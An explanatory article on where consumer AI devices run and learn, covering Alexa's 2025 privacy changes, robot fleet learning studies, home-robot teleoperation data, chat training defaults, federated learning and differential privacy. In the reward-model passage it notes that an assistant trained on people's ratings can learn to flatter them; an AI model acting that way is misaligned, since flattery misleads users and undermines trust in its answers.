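# Shared Cloud Learning and On-Device Personalisation in Consumer AI Devices

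## Where a device runs its model and where it learns

Phones, smart speakers, home robots and other consumer devices use artificial intelligence to recognise speech, interpret pictures, answer questions and carry out chores. They can improve with use in two ways. A company can pool recordings, corrections and ratings from many customers to improve one shared model, or each device can adapt a private copy to its owner or household. Many products combine the two, and the combination affects how well a product works for a new owner, what the maker learns about that owner, and what happens when the learning goes wrong.

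### The basic terms

In this field, a model is a program whose behaviour depends on a large set of numbers called weights, or parameters. Even the small speech recogniser Amazon built to run inside its Echo speakers has millions of weights, according to VentureBeat, and the language models behind current assistants have billions.

Inference is the use of a finished model. The device supplies an input, such as a second of sound, and the program combines it with the model's weights (mostly by multiplying matrices) to produce an output, such as a word. This leaves the weights unchanged. Training is the process that sets them. A training program compares the model's outputs with the desired ones, measures the error, and adjusts each weight slightly to reduce it, over a great many examples. Fine-tuning is further training of an already trained model on a smaller, more specific set of examples,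 such as recordings from noisy kitchens. Reinforcement learning uses scores instead of example answers. The model produces an output, a person or a program rates the result, and training makes highly rated behaviour more likely.

A model can be written as y = f(x, w), where x is the input, w the weights and y the output. Inference computes y, and training changes w. A device can therefore treat two people differently without learning in the strict sense. If the software adds "this user is a vegetarian" to x, the answer changes while w stays the same for everyone.

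### Three questions about any device

The usual labels for a product, "cloud" and "local", leave at least three things unspecified: where the model runs (which computer performs the inference); where the data goes (what leaves the home, who keeps it and for how long); and whose data changes the model's weights. The data here is interaction data, which is whatever a device records in use, such as speech, text, video, corrections, ratings and the outcomes of tasks.

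Companies often run a model on the device for reasons unrelated to learning or privacy. Amazon Science's *On-device speech processing makes Alexa faster, lower-bandwidth* lists the benefits of moving speech recognition out of the data centre as shorter delays, less network traffic and service in cars with patchy connections. A companion piece, *How to make on-device speech recognition practical*, describes "neural diffing", a technique for reducing the bandwidth used by model updates. A speaker that works this way runs the model itself but still receives new weights from Amazon rather than learning them on the device.

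The table sets out six arrangements. Some are real Alexa features (Alexa is the voice assistant on Echo speakers) and some are general designs.

| Arrangement | Where the model runs | Where the data goes | Whose data changes the weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary Alexa request | Mostly Amazon's cloud | Recording goes to Amazon | Many customers' |
| Alexa's Local Voice Control | The Echo | Recording goes to Amazon later | Many customers' |
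| Cloud assistant built only on licensed and public data | The vendor's cloud | Request goes to the vendor | No user's |
| Fixed model on a phone, the same for every owner | The phone | Nothing leaves | No user's |
| Phone that fine-tunes a private copy | The phone | Nothing leaves | The owner's alone |
| Phone taking part in federated learning | The phone | Computed changes to the weights leave; recordings stay | Many users' |

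Local Voice Control lets some Echo models switch lights and plugs when the internet is down, so the speaker must be processing the request itself. The Echo still uploads the recording when the connection returns, according to Amazon's *Alexa and Alexa Device FAQs*. The entry "Many customers'" in the two Alexa rows is based on Amazon's general statement that it trains on customers' interactions; Amazon does not give a separate account for each feature. According to the same FAQs, some Echo models with cameras can recognise a raised palm as the signal to silence a timer without sending any images to the cloud.

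Running a model on a server does not require the operator to train it on what users send. The closest documented case of a cloud model that trains on nobody's recordings comes from AWS, Amazon's cloud-computing arm. AWS's *Amazon Model Training & Privacy* lists licensed, open-source, proprietary and public data as the training material for the general-purpose models AWS offers its customers, and adds that personal information in this data is generally incidental. However, "proprietary" is a broad term, and the statement concerns AWS's models, not Alexa.

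The three answers are only partly linked. Cloud inference requires some data to leave the device, if only for a few seconds. But running a model locally does not guarantee that data stays on the device, and data that reaches a company's servers may or may not be used for training. In federated learning, devices compute changes to a shared model and send those changes instead of recordings, so many people's data can alter the model's weights while the recordings stay on the devices.

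### The 2025 change to the Echo

A dispute over the Echo in March 2025 turned on just these distinctions, and much of the commentary ran them together.

An ordinary Alexa request begins on the speaker, which listens for its wake word by matching patterns of sound. When it detects a match, it shows a light and streams audio to Amazon, where a more powerful system checks for the wake word again and cuts off the stream if it finds none. Amazon's servers then turn the speech into text. In NPR's *Amazon smart speakers disable a privacy setting that allowed local storage* (2025), Jennifer Tuohy, who covers smart homes for The Verge, said that cloud models then work out what the user meant, route the request to the right service and return the result.

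Since 2021 a few owners had been able to choose to have their commands recognised on the device. SlashGear's *Amazon Skips The Cloud With Local Alexa Processing* reported at the launch that certain American models could do this on Amazon's own AZ1 chip, if the owner opted in. The setting was called "Do Not Send Voice Recordings". It was hard to engineer because each speech-processing task had run on its own powerful server in the cloud, and Amazon's engineers had to compress the models heavily to fit them into a speaker.

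Amazon ended the option on 28 March 2025. By then it worked on the fourth-generation Echo Dot, the Echo Show 10 and the Echo Show 15, and only in the United States with the device set to English, according to SecurityWeek's *Amazon Ends Little-Used Privacy Feature That Let Echo Users Opt Out*. Amazon said less than 0.03% of customers used it. It told them by email that it was ending the option because it was expanding Alexa with "generative AI features that rely on the processing power of Amazon's secure cloud". These features were part of Alexa+, a new version of the assistant built on large language models.

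These three models had not been handling commands entirely by themselves, though several reports gave that impression. TechRadar's *No, Amazon isn't changing how all Echos process your voice requests* pointed out that the speaker turned speech into text and sent the text to Amazon's cloud, where the assistant interpreted it and composed the response. The option kept only the audio of a person's voice at home.

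This makes Amazon's reason incomplete. The need for cloud computing explains why a speaker must send the user's words, but it does not, on its own, explain why the speaker must send the audio. A speaker cannot run a large language model, but the option never required it to, because a model in the cloud can work from a transcript, which is what these speakers were sending. Iqbal, an expert interviewed by WashU (Washington University in St. Louis), also said that speakers cannot run these models, but added that other designs would leave users more control.

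The audio may carry information that the transcript loses, such as tone of voice, which TechRadar suggested Alexa+ might use. Accuracy is another possible reason, but the accounts conflict. Reid, in *Amazon quietly disables two key privacy features in its Alexa speakers*, wrote that on-device processing remained less accurate than the cloud, whereas Amazon's Mevawalla had told VentureBeat years earlier that the company's on-device model matched or beat its cloud model. The simplest explanation may be low use, which Tuohy understood to be Amazon's primary reason. Fewer than three customers in ten thousand used the separate speech system, which would make it easy for a company to drop.

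### What "don't save recordings" does

Amazon automatically moved the affected customers to "Don't save recordings", a setting generally available to Echo owners. It has a similar name but offers quite different protection, because it sends the audio to Amazon, which deletes it after processing the request. Amazon also deletes any recordings it had already saved.

Amazon keeps text for longer. *Alexa, Echo Devices, and Your Privacy*, an Amazon help page current in autumn 2026, states that the company keeps transcripts and typed requests for 30 days after the customer's last interaction in a chat, both to let customers review their requests and to improve their experience and Amazon's services. Customers can manually delete the transcripts sooner, but Amazon may still keep other records, including reminders, shopping lists, products searched for and actions that Alexa took. If the customer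 has reported a problem or clicked the thumbs-down icon, Amazon also keeps a copy of the related text.

General requests still work under "Don't save recordings". Voice ID, which Alexa uses to tell household members apart, does not, because Amazon deletes a customer's voice ID when they choose that setting. Popular Science's *Alexa is about to send everything you tell it to Amazon* listed music preferences, shopping and reminders among the personalised tasks that would stop working without Voice ID, and Reid, a doctoral candidate at the Australian National University, mentioned personal calendar events. Reid treated the loss of Voice ID as a second change alongside the end of local processing. It affected a wider group, since it applied to any Echo owner who chose not to save recordings, not only to owners of three models.

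### What Amazon said about training, and what the press said

None of the above settles whose data changes the weights, but some of the press presented the March 2025 change as a decision about training. Startup Daily's *Amazon’s going to send your Alexa conversations to its cloud* put "for AI training, whether you like it or not" in its headline, and argued that Amazon would hold recordings long enough to train its generative AI on them. The passages of Amazon's email that the press quoted do not support this, since they concern processing power and promise deletion after each request. Gizmodo's *Amazon Will Listen to All Your Voice Recordings If You Use Alexa+* was more careful on this point than its title. It recalled that Amazon had acknowledged training on Alexa recordings in 2023, and reported that the company had not clarified whether it still did.

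The 2023 acknowledgement was less new than the coverage implied. After NBC reported that Amazon was using conversations with Alexa for product development, an Amazon spokesperson told Gizmodo that the company had long trained its algorithms on customers' voice recordings. Four years earlier, according to Popular Science, Bloomberg had reported that some Amazon employees listened to around 1,000 clips a shift to help train the system.

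Amazon says on its current privacy help page that it uses Alexa interactions "to train Amazon's machine learning models", and that people review an "extremely small sample" of them, for instance to catch cases where Alexa mistook a request about Austin for one about Boston. It justifies the training by saying that a speech model needs examples of many accents, vocabularies and rooms. Amazon's *Alexa Terms of Use* (2026), updated on 14 May, include content from the use of its services among the training sources for Alexa's models.

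So the press was right that Amazon trains on what customers say to Alexa, but had no good evidence that this was why the local option ended. It remains unclear which models learn from which data. The recogniser that turns speech into text is separate from the large language model that composes a response, and Amazon does not say in its statements whether customers' recordings are used to train both. Amazon's *Generative AI Development Disclosure* covers voice assistants and acknowledges that training data may contain personal information "in some cases", but does not mention Alexa recordings.

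### How Alexa+ handles recordings now

By October 2026, Amazon (2026) counted hundreds of millions of customers for the new Alexa, and the March 2025 arrangement was still in place. Under the May 2026 terms, a recording of each spoken request goes to the cloud. Customers can have Amazon delete recordings and transcripts after three or 18 months, keep them until the customer deletes them manually, or save no recordings. A separate training setting, which TechRadar's *Every Alexa privacy setting and how to change them* locates under "Help Improve Alexa", stops Amazon from using voice recordings to develop new features and improve speech recognition. Amazon describes this setting as a control for voice recordings, so it is unclear how far it covers transcripts.

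Joining Alexa+ turns on Follow Up Mode, which lets a customer keep talking without repeating the wake word. In this mode, Alexa can sometimes treat a remark to someone else in the room as a request. Alexa+ customers also cannot delete their history by voice, although users of the older Alexa can. Amazon's *Ask Alexa to Delete Your Voice History* directs Alexa+ customers to the app or the website.

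Meanwhile, Amazon has put more computing power into the speaker. The Echo Dot it released in October 2026 has a chip with an AI accelerator, which helps the device detect conversation and filter out background noise. More inference now happens in the home, but the recording still goes to Amazon.

### The shared model and the personal instance

Of the three questions, the most useful for telling kinds of learning apart is whose data changes the weights. The two extremes are a shared model and a personal instance. A shared model is one set of weights that serves many users and that its maker improves with data from many of them. A personal instance is a model together with the weights, memory or settings adapted to one person or household, wherever these are stored. It can therefore sit on a company's server. For example, Amazon builds an acoustic model of a customer's voice for Alexa's voice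 ID and keeps it in the cloud.

Local processing does not make a device personal either. Reid suggests the Home Assistant Voice Preview to people uncomfortable with Amazon's settings because it can process speech on the device, though it has fewer functions and needs a good deal of tinkering. If its speech model is the same for every buyer and never changes, the model is an example of neither shared cloud learning nor on-device personalisation. It is only a base model, the common model that a vendor ships and that personal adaptation can build on.

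Most of the interesting designs combine learning from many users with personalisation for each one. A vendor can improve a base model with data from many homes, then add a small set of extra weights for each household, known as an adapter. It can instead leave the weights unchanged and add stored notes about the user to the model's input, a method called retrieval. Alexa combines models trained on many customers' requests with a memory for each customer, so someone who has told it they like Thai food may later get a restaurant recommendation that reflects this.

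## How a shared model learns from a fleet of devices

All the devices that run versions of the same shared model make up a fleet. A company that pools data from its customers' devices updates the shared model in a repeating cycle. The devices act using the current version and upload records of what happened. People or programs label the outcomes, software selects the records worth learning from, and a training program uses them to adjust the shared weights. The company then tests the new version and sends it to every device, and the devices start recording how it behaves.

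Amazon's statements about Alexa cover the two ends of this loop but very little of the middle. Robotics researchers publish much more, and the steps are easier to follow with robots because anyone can see whether a robot has closed a box. Chao Yu, Shu'ang Yu and colleagues (2026) give an unusually complete account in *Learning from Fleet Experience*, a joint project of Tsinghua University, the robot maker AgiBot and the computing company Infinigence AI. They call their version of the loop Collective Experience Learning.

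### From an attempt to a training record

Roboticists call the model that controls a robot its policy. In this project, the policy receives pictures from three cameras (one on the head and one on each wrist), the positions of the robot's joints and a short instruction such as "Pack the phone." It returns the next second of movement as 30 small steps, each a list of 16 numbers for the two arms and their grippers. The policy runs on servers in the cloud, so the robots send their pictures there and wait for the movements to come back.

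People taught the policy in two early stages. They first recorded demonstrations by steering the robots through each task, and the policy learned to imitate them. In the second stage, expert correction, the robot worked by itself while an operator watched, took over when it was about to go wrong, and then handed control back. The policy learned to imitate what the operator did while in control. For packing a phone into its box, demonstrations alone produced a policy that succeeded in 1.7% of attempts, and expert correction raised that to 79.2%.

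After that, the fleet learned from its own attempts, with no further demonstrations or corrections. Each recording stayed at the robot site until an operator marked the attempt as a success or a failure. The system then sent it to the training servers as a single file. If a robot broke down during an attempt, the system discarded the partial recording.

A typical phone-packing record took up 1.58 gigabytes, and each robot finished one about every four minutes. A household robot uploading at that rate would need about 50 megabits per second of upload bandwidth. The record size matches that of uncompressed images, so a commercial product could shrink it a great deal, but a company with robots in thousands of homes would still have good reason to choose which data to upload.

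### How failures select what to practise

The simplest way to use success and failure labels is to train the policy to imitate all the successful attempts equally. But a successful attempt of two or three minutes consists mostly of things the robot already does well. When a robot fails, Yu and colleagues' software therefore searches successful attempts from the whole fleet for moments that resemble those just before the failure. The policy then trains on the matching moments more often, and it never imitates the failed actions.

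The search works as follows:

1. The software cuts a clip of up to three seconds from the failed attempt. The clip ends a third of a second before the recording does, because the last frames may show only the aftermath.
2. It turns each frame into a list of numbers describing the pictures and the robot's posture, and does the same for every frame of every stored success.
3. It slides the failed clip along each success to find the best match. Successive frames of the clip must match frames one or two apart in the success, so the order of events has to agree but the speed can differ. The score is the average distance between matched frames.
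4. It takes the best match from each of the ten closest successes and extends it by a second on either side.

Every one-second piece of successful action in the store has a priority, w, and the training program picks pieces to practise with probability proportional to w. After each search, the software updates all the priorities:

new w = 0.88 × old w + (share of the piece that lies inside a matched stretch)

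A new piece starts with a priority of 0.5. The next search multiplies this by 0.88, giving 0.44, and adds 1 if the whole piece matches, giving 1.44. The policy then practises a fully matched piece about three times as often as an unmatched one. The boost halves after five or six more searches unless the same kind of failure keeps occurring.

A simplified model explains why this should help. Suppose a task has several stages, and the robot fails at stage k with probability φₖ if it reaches that stage. The chance of completing the whole task is (1 − φ₁)(1 − φ₂)…, and the benefit of practising stage k is, to a first approximation, proportional to φₖ². Practising a stage that fails 20% of the time therefore brings 16 times the benefit of practising one that fails 5% of the time. The proof of this result assumes that the search favours the weaker stages, so only an experiment can show whether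 the method works in practice.

The experiment supports it. Sixteen robots learning to pack phones started with a success rate of 79.2%. The full method raised it to 86.7%, whereas training only on the fleet's own successes, and imitating them all equally, lowered it to 64.2%. The full method was also sensitive to its settings. Its success rate fell to 57.5% when the researchers removed the extra second on either side of each match, and to 75.0% when they sent new weights to the robots every 100 training steps instead of every 500.

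In this system, while data collection continued, new weights went straight to the servers that controlled the robots, and the formal tests came at the end of training. That is reasonable in a laboratory where operators watch every machine. A company updating robots in people's kitchens would want to test each version before release, and probably try it on a small part of the fleet first, because a bad update would otherwise reach every robot.

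### What the fleet gained

The researchers tested five tabletop tasks. They ran 120 trials of each policy, split between two robots that had contributed no training data. The table compares the policy before fleet learning with the one trained on the largest fleet, and includes the average score of six people steering the robots by remote control.

| Task | Largest fleet | Before fleet learning | After | Human operators |
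|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arranging flowers | 16 robots | 98.3% | 99.2% | 90.8% |
| Folding a T-shirt | 16 robots | 85.8% | 98.3% | 82.5% |
| Plugging in a charger and moving a phone | 16 robots | 60.0% | 97.5% | 71.7% |
| Screwing a stool together | 32 robots | 81.7% | 93.3% | 83.3% |
| Packing a phone | 96 robots | 79.2% | 98.3% | 75.0% |

Individual operators' success rates varied widely around the human averages. On phone packing, one operator succeeded in only 5 of 20 attempts, while two others each succeeded in 19. The final policy was about as reliable as the best operators and much more reliable than the typical one.

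Phone packing is also the task with the most complete data on fleet size. The policy's score started at 79.2% and fell to 50.8% with four robots and 70.8% with eight. It rose to 86.7% with 16 robots, 92.5% with 32, 95.0% with 64 and 98.3% with 96. With 120 trials per policy, chance can easily move a score of around 80% by several points, so the gain with 16 robots is less certain than the gain with 96. Eight robots also made the stool policy worse, from 81.7% to 75.0%. The paper suggests that a small fleet does not collect enough varied successes to match the ways the policy fails.

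Expert correction on a single robot hurt performance far more. When tested on other robots, the charging policy fell from 15.8% to 0.8% and the stool policy from 63.3% to 1.7%. The authors suspect that the policy had overfitted to one machine and one operator's habits.

Another result in the same paper suggests that a device can learn something useful from a few dozen attempts of its own if it does not rewrite the whole model. For comparison, the team tried a method called RLT, which left the starting policy's weights unchanged and trained a small add-on model, on one robot, to adjust its movements. With a person stepping in during difficult parts, RLT raised phone packing from 79.2% to 85.0% and charging from 60.0% to 75.8%, though it did slightly worse than the starting policy on flowers and stools.

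The experiment also does not separate the effect of more robots from the effect of more data. Each robot collected data for the same length of time, so 96 robots produced roughly six times as much data as 16. A smaller fleet running for longer might have done as well. The researchers did not vary the number of robots while holding the total amount of data fixed, which would have separated the two effects.

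### The work that people still did

The fleet needed no new expert actions, but running it still took a lot of human work. The 96-robot run lasted from 10:37 to 18:30, with an hour off for the operators' lunch, and produced 9,834 attempts. Someone had to judge each attempt and put the phone, manual, cable and charger back in their places before the next. Operators also watched for safety problems and repaired robots. A fault occurred somewhere in the fleet every 22 minutes on average, but the other robots kept working, and only 1.3% of total robot time was lost to faults.

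Letting each robot work at its own pace was essential. The researchers estimated that if every update had waited for one attempt from each robot, the fleet would have collected only a third as many attempts. Consumer devices are even harder to synchronise because their owners switch them off or move them, and their internet connections drop.

The setting was also very unlike a home. All the robots were the same model and worked at one site, at tables laid out for a single task, and each task had its own policy. Tests on two robots that had supplied no data show that the learning carries over to other machines of the same kind, but not how well the policy would work in an unfamiliar kitchen. A different project, with training data from 104 locations, offers better evidence on that. A household robot would also have nobody standing by to label its attempts, so it would have to rely on its owner's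 complaints, a program that judges success from video, or paid reviewers who watch the recordings.

### Learning how good an action is

Collective Experience Learning uses a failure only to decide which successes to practise more. A failed attempt contains more information, because much of it may have gone well before one bad grasp ruined it. *Learning while Deploying* (Wang, Li and colleagues, May 2026), from another group that includes AgiBot researchers, uses reinforcement learning to try to learn from the whole attempt.

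Their system trains a second model, known as a value function, to estimate how promising a situation is and how good a particular action would be in it. The only reward is 1 for completing the task and 0 otherwise. That raises an obvious problem: if a robot spends four minutes making tea and then spills it, which of its thousands of movements was to blame? The value function spreads the final result backwards. It learns to make its score for each one-second action match a target:

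target = reward during that second + 0.997 × (a fairly optimistic estimate of the value of the situation that follows)

An action just before success gets a high score, and each earlier action gets a slightly lower one. Actions that lead to dead ends get low scores even if the robot performed them smoothly. To estimate what will follow an action, the system predicts a range of values. It uses a value from the upper part of that range when the predictions agree and a more cautious one when they are spread out, so that it credits rare successes without trusting unreliable predictions. In one successful tea-making run, the predicted value rose from about 0.4 to 1.0, while in a failed run it stalled near 0.6.

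Once the value function can score actions, the training program uses it to work out how a small change to a movement would alter the score, then adjusts the policy slightly towards higher-scoring movements. The value function stays on the central servers and only the updated policy goes out to the robots. A finished attempt typically became available for training within 41 seconds, and a new policy typically reached a robot 38 seconds after its release.

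Wang and colleagues used 16 robots to train one policy for eight tasks. Four involved restocking shelves, fridges and freezers in a grocery shop. The others were brewing tea, mixing a cocktail, making fruit juice and packing shoes, which took longer, at three to five minutes each. The average score rose from 76% for a policy trained only on demonstrations to 95% after four hours of fleet learning.

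The 95% figure combines two measures. For the grocery tasks, it uses the share of attempts that succeeded, which averaged about 99%. For the long tasks, it uses the average score across individual steps, which was 91%, with half credit for a step that was imperfect or needed a second try. A robot that failed one step in eight on every attempt would score 87.5% on the step-based measure without ever completing the job properly. The 95% figure is therefore not comparable with the success rates for phone packing.

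Most of the improvement came before deployment. The researchers had already applied the same learning method to 652 hours of stored data, about a third of it from failures and deliberate exploration of mistakes, which raised the average score from 76% to 88%. The fleet's roughly 60 robot-hours added another seven points, concentrated in the long tasks, where the score rose from 79% to 91%. For a company that already has a large archive of its devices' failures, the cheapest way to improve may be to use that archive better.

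The two systems also differ in how they involve people. Wang and colleagues kept operators ready to take over when a robot needed correcting, and the system learned from those corrections along with the robots' own actions. Yu and colleagues used no corrections at that stage and reported better results than a value-based method called RECAP on all five of their tasks. However, they gave RECAP only one round of improvement, while its original designers used several, and nobody has yet compared the two fleet systems on the same tasks. It is therefore too early to say whether selecting successes works better than learning values.

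### Gathering data in people's homes

Companies that put robots into homes have to collect data while providing something customers will pay for. People still control the robots for much of the work.

1X, a Norwegian-American company, sells a humanoid robot called NEO for household chores. Mielnik (2026), in *Nagrali wideo o rękach robota. Twórcy 1X NEO mieli dobry powód*, gave the price as $20,000, or $499 a month by subscription, and said the first American homes were due to receive it at the end of 2026. He added that operators would control it at first, which had raised doubts about privacy. In October, Компьютерра's *Гуманоиды наконец-то пришли в квартиры, но с одним неловким нюансом* (2026) still described NEO as working under an operator in a virtual-reality headset.

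A remote operator has to see inside a home to steer a robot through it. When 1X opened orders for its NEO robot in October 2025, it said owners would schedule remote control for chores that NEO had not yet learned. It also promised that owners could put parts of the home off limits and have the software blur people, and that operators would connect only with the owner's approval. 1X made these promises before NEO had reached customers, so they are better evidence of the intended design than of what owners experience.

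In a remote session, the customer gets a chore done and the company gets a demonstration, which consists of camera images paired with the movements a skilled person made in response to them. Home robots are still largely at the stage that came before fleet learning in the laboratory work, when people supplied the actions.

Tau Robotics, a San Francisco start-up, is more explicit about the exchange. It rents out remotely controlled humanoid robots for cleaning, and in July 2026 it charged selected applicants $30 an hour, according to ABC News' *San Francisco company offers cleaning service using humanoid robots* (2026). Broderick (2026) reported in *A startup in California is renting out humanoid robots* that the robots can vacuum, wipe kitchen counters and take out the rubbish. By November, the price was $60 for a weekly visit by two robots or $100 for a single visit, according to Newsroom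 America's *MIT Technology Review Tests Humanoid Robot Cleaning Service in San Francisco* (2026).

MarketWatch's *Can a $55,000 robot load the dishwasher?* (2026) describes the terms of a robot cleaning that its reporter booked with Tau. Tau tells customers that it sets the price with data collection in mind, so they get a cheap cleaning and Tau gets to use their home for training. Customers must allow live video to be sent to operators at Tau's headquarters a few miles away. They can keep the robots out of the bedroom and bathroom, and can ask Tau to delete their data after the visit. Otherwise, Tau keeps the footage indefinitely, unblurred, to train future models.

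The reporter put away her post and taped paper over photos of herself before the robots arrived, then wondered whether she had been paranoid. Koch, of Tau, said that many people would never accept a camera in the house, while many others "just want us to fold their underwear". These preferences affect the model as well as the business, because Tau can learn only from homes whose owners accept the terms, and only from the rooms they leave open.

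Weinzierl, a cofounder, told MIT Technology Review that the robot could already vacuum and mop by itself, according to Newsroom America. To make beds and fold laundry, it copies the motions of a person, which sensors transmit. On the magazine's first visit, the robot struggled with the front stairs and stalled repeatedly, which Weinzierl blamed on heat shutting down the remote operator's equipment. The second visit went better, though the robot left taps dripping and knocked things over.

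Tau had completed only a couple of hundred cleanings by then. If each took about an hour, the total would be a few hundred robot-hours, less than the 660 that the 96-robot fleet logged in one day. An hour of home data is probably more useful for a household robot than an hour of fleet data, because the floor plan and the mess differ with every visit. But home data accumulates slowly, and the experts cited in CBS News' *Are humanoid robots ready to scrub your kitchen* expect it to be years before humanoids are more widely used in homes.

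### How conversations become training data

Chat assistants went through this stage long ago. They have hundreds of millions of users, and every conversation already passes through the company's servers, so collecting it requires no extra upload. Labelling the conversations is harder, because a conversation about a difficult landlord has no result as clear as whether a robot packed the phone.

To get round this, companies let users click a thumbs-up or thumbs-down icon, choose between two answers shown side by side, or ask the assistant to try again. They also pay reviewers to read samples and rate or rewrite the answers. They can then fine-tune the model on the good answers, much as Yu and colleagues trained on successful attempts, or use the ratings to train a reward model, which predicts how highly people would rate an answer.

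Reward models usually learn from comparisons. If r(x, A) is the model's score for answer A to request x, the standard formula for the probability that a person prefers A to B is

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(x, A) − r(x, B)))

Two answers with equal scores each have a 50% probability of being chosen, and a lead of 2 points gives the higher-scoring answer about 88%. The training program adjusts the scores until these probabilities fit the choices people made, then trains the assistant to write answers that score highly. The reward model does a similar job to the value function in the robot system. But the robot's score ultimately depends on whether the tea got made, while the assistant's depends on whether somebody liked the answer, so the assistant can learn to flatter people.

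Whether a person's conversations enter this process depends mostly on a default setting. By late 2025, OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had similar policies for personal accounts, under which the company may train on conversations unless the user turns a setting off. In ChatGPT the setting is called "Improve the model for everyone". In Gemini the setting also controls whether Google keeps a history of the user's activity, so users who opt out of training also give up the saved history. For accounts that businesses pay for, training is generally off unless the customer agrees to it.

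Anthropic was the last of the three to adopt this default. Until 2025 it did not ordinarily train on consumers' chats with its assistant, Claude. That autumn it required existing users to choose whether to allow training, on a screen where the switch was already set to allow it. Those who agreed also let Anthropic keep their data for up to five years, instead of the usual 30 days. Amazon's default for Alexa is broadly similar.

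Users' controls over their data have exceptions that are easy to miss. Under OpenAI's policy, if a user has turned training off but then clicks thumbs-up or thumbs-down on an answer, OpenAI may train on the whole conversation. Google's human reviewers see a sample of Gemini conversations, and the company can keep the reviewed ones for up to three years, separately from the user's account, even if the user deletes the history. Turning a training setting off keeps new conversations out of later training runs but does not change the weights of finished models.

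## Learning from many users without reading their data

In the chat services and robot fleets described so far, the company holds the conversations or videos it trains on, and its staff can open them. Phone makers also train shared models on material that their staff should not be able to read, such as what people type in private messages. Their main method is federated learning, which Google introduced in 2016. *Toward provably private learning from federated data*, by Daly, Xiao and colleagues at Google (2026), lists several Android features that came from federated learning, including next-word prediction, emoji suggestions and suggested replies. Apple built a similar system, which led to models for its QuickType keyboard and Siri's speech recognition.

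### One round of federated learning

Suppose a keyboard's shared model has a weight that controls how readily it suggests "tomorrow" after "see you". The weight is currently 2.0, and three phones take part in a round of training.

1. The server sends the current weight to all three phones.
2. Each phone trains its own copy on what its owner has typed. Ana often writes "see you tomorrow", so her copy rises to 2.6. Ben prefers "see you later", so his falls to 1.7. Chloe's rises to 2.3.
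3. The phones send back only the changes: +0.6, −0.3 and +0.3.
4. The server averages the changes, which gives +0.2, and raises the shared weight to 2.2.

The next round starts from 2.2, usually with different phones. A real keyboard model has millions of weights, and a round of Google's training uses data from 6,500 phones. Some systems give more influence to phones with more examples. If Ana had 10 examples, Ben 20 and Chloe 30, the weighted average change would be +0.15.

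The resulting model is still shared, so it is a compromise between its users. After this round, Ben's keyboard suggests "tomorrow" more readily than before, although he never writes it.

### Adding up changes without seeing them

Ana's messages stayed on her phone, but whoever runs the server can see that her phone pushed "tomorrow" upwards and can guess why. In a real model, a change to weights linked to the name of a medicine would reveal more, and researchers have sometimes reconstructed training examples from weight changes.

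Secure aggregation is a cryptographic method that lets the server compute the sum of the phones' changes without seeing any individual change. Each pair of phones first agrees on a secret random number, called a mask. One phone adds the mask to its change and the other subtracts it from its own, so the masks cancel in the sum.

| Phone | Real change | Masks | Number sent to the server |
|---|---|---|---|
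| Ana | +0.6 | +7.1 (with Ben), +3.4 (with Chloe) | 11.1 |
| Ben | −0.3 | −7.1 (with Ana), +5.2 (with Chloe) | −2.2 |
| Chloe | +0.3 | −3.4 (with Ana), −5.2 (with Ben) | −8.3 |
| Total | +0.6 | 0 | 0.6 |

The three numbers that arrive look nothing like the real changes, but adding them cancels the masks and leaves 0.6. Dividing that by three gives the same +0.2 as before.

A working system uses whole numbers that wrap round like the hours on a clock, so a masked number is equally likely to take any value and reveals nothing by itself. The system must also cope with phones that drop out. If Chloe's battery died before her phone sent its number, her masks would remain in Ana's and Ben's numbers and the total would be useless. The protocol that Bonawitz and colleagues published in 2017 splits the secrets behind each phone's masks among the other phones. If enough of them stay connected, they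 can help the server remove a missing phone's masks.

The server still gets an exact total, which can reveal private information. An operator who secretly controlled Ben's and Chloe's phones could subtract their changes from the total to get Ana's. If only one person in a large group types a certain surname, the total will show that somebody did, and the finished keyboard might suggest the name to strangers.

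### Differential privacy

Differential privacy is a mathematical limit on how much anyone can learn about one person from a result, however much else they know. *How to DP-fy Your Data* (Ponomareva, Xu and colleagues, 2026) explains that the outcome should be roughly the same whether or not any one person's data was used. Programs achieve this by adding random noise.

The formal definition compares two datasets, S and S′, that are identical except for one person's data. A randomised procedure M is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for every such pair and every set of possible results E,

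P[M(S) ∈ E] ≤ e^ε × P[M(S′) ∈ E] + δ

The number ε (epsilon) controls how much one person's data can change the probability of a result. If ε is 0.1, including Ana's data can make a result at most about 1.11 times as likely. The limit rises to about 2.72 times if ε is 1 and about 148 times if ε is 5. δ (delta) is a small allowance for results that break this limit, and engineers usually set it far below one divided by the number of users.

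The strength of a privacy guarantee depends on how much of a person's data it covers. The guarantee in *Private Federated Learning using Preference-Optimized Synthetic Data* (Hou, Wang and colleagues, 2025) covers everything a user has on the device, while the one in *Distributed and Private Textual Data Synthesis from Embeddings* (Bao, Chang and colleagues, 2026) covers each text separately. For somebody who has typed thousands of messages, the second guarantee is much weaker.

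Privacy losses add up. If a company publishes two results about the same people, each with an ε of 1, the combined guarantee is an ε of 2 in the worst case. Engineers therefore set a total in advance, called a privacy budget. Each noisy result uses up part of it, and when nothing is left they have to stop using the data. Further work on a published result uses none of the budget, because no calculation can extract more about the users than the result already contains.

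In federated learning, the system first shrinks any change above a fixed limit, so that no single phone can affect the total much. With a limit of 0.5, Ana's +0.6 becomes +0.5 and the total falls from 0.6 to 0.5. The system then adds noise to the total, say with a standard deviation of 1. Averaged over three phones, the noise is 0.33 and the change is only 0.17, so the round is useless. With 6,500 phones, the noise in the average falls to 0.00015. Differential privacy therefore works best for companies with a very large number of devices.

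### Coin flips and rare phrases

A phone can also add the noise itself, before it reports anything. The oldest method is randomised response, which comes from surveys about embarrassing subjects. Suppose a company wants to know how many of a million phone owners have used a certain phrase. Each phone flips a virtual coin and reports the true answer if it lands heads. Otherwise, it flips again and reports yes for heads or no for tails.

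If 1% of owners have really used the phrase, truthful answers produce yeses from 0.5% of all the phones and random answers produce another 25%. About 25.5% of the phones therefore report yes, and the company can work backwards:

estimated share = 2 × (25.5% − 25%) = 1%

The random coin flips produce a standard error of about 0.09 percentage points, so the estimate will fall between 0.91% and 1.09% about two times in three.

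A single report reveals little about the phone's owner. A phone whose true answer is yes reports yes 75% of the time, and one whose true answer is no reports yes 25% of the time. The ratio of these probabilities is 3, so ε is the natural logarithm of 3, or about 1.1. If someone discovers that Ana's phone reported yes, the probability that she used the phrase rises from 1% to only 2.9%.

Now suppose that only 100 of the million people have used a phrase. An error of 0.09 percentage points corresponds to about 870 people, so the company cannot tell 100 users from none. Surveying 100 million phones would increase the error to about 8,700 people but reduce it as a share of the total. The company could then detect phrases that a smaller percentage of people use, but still not a phrase that only a handful use.

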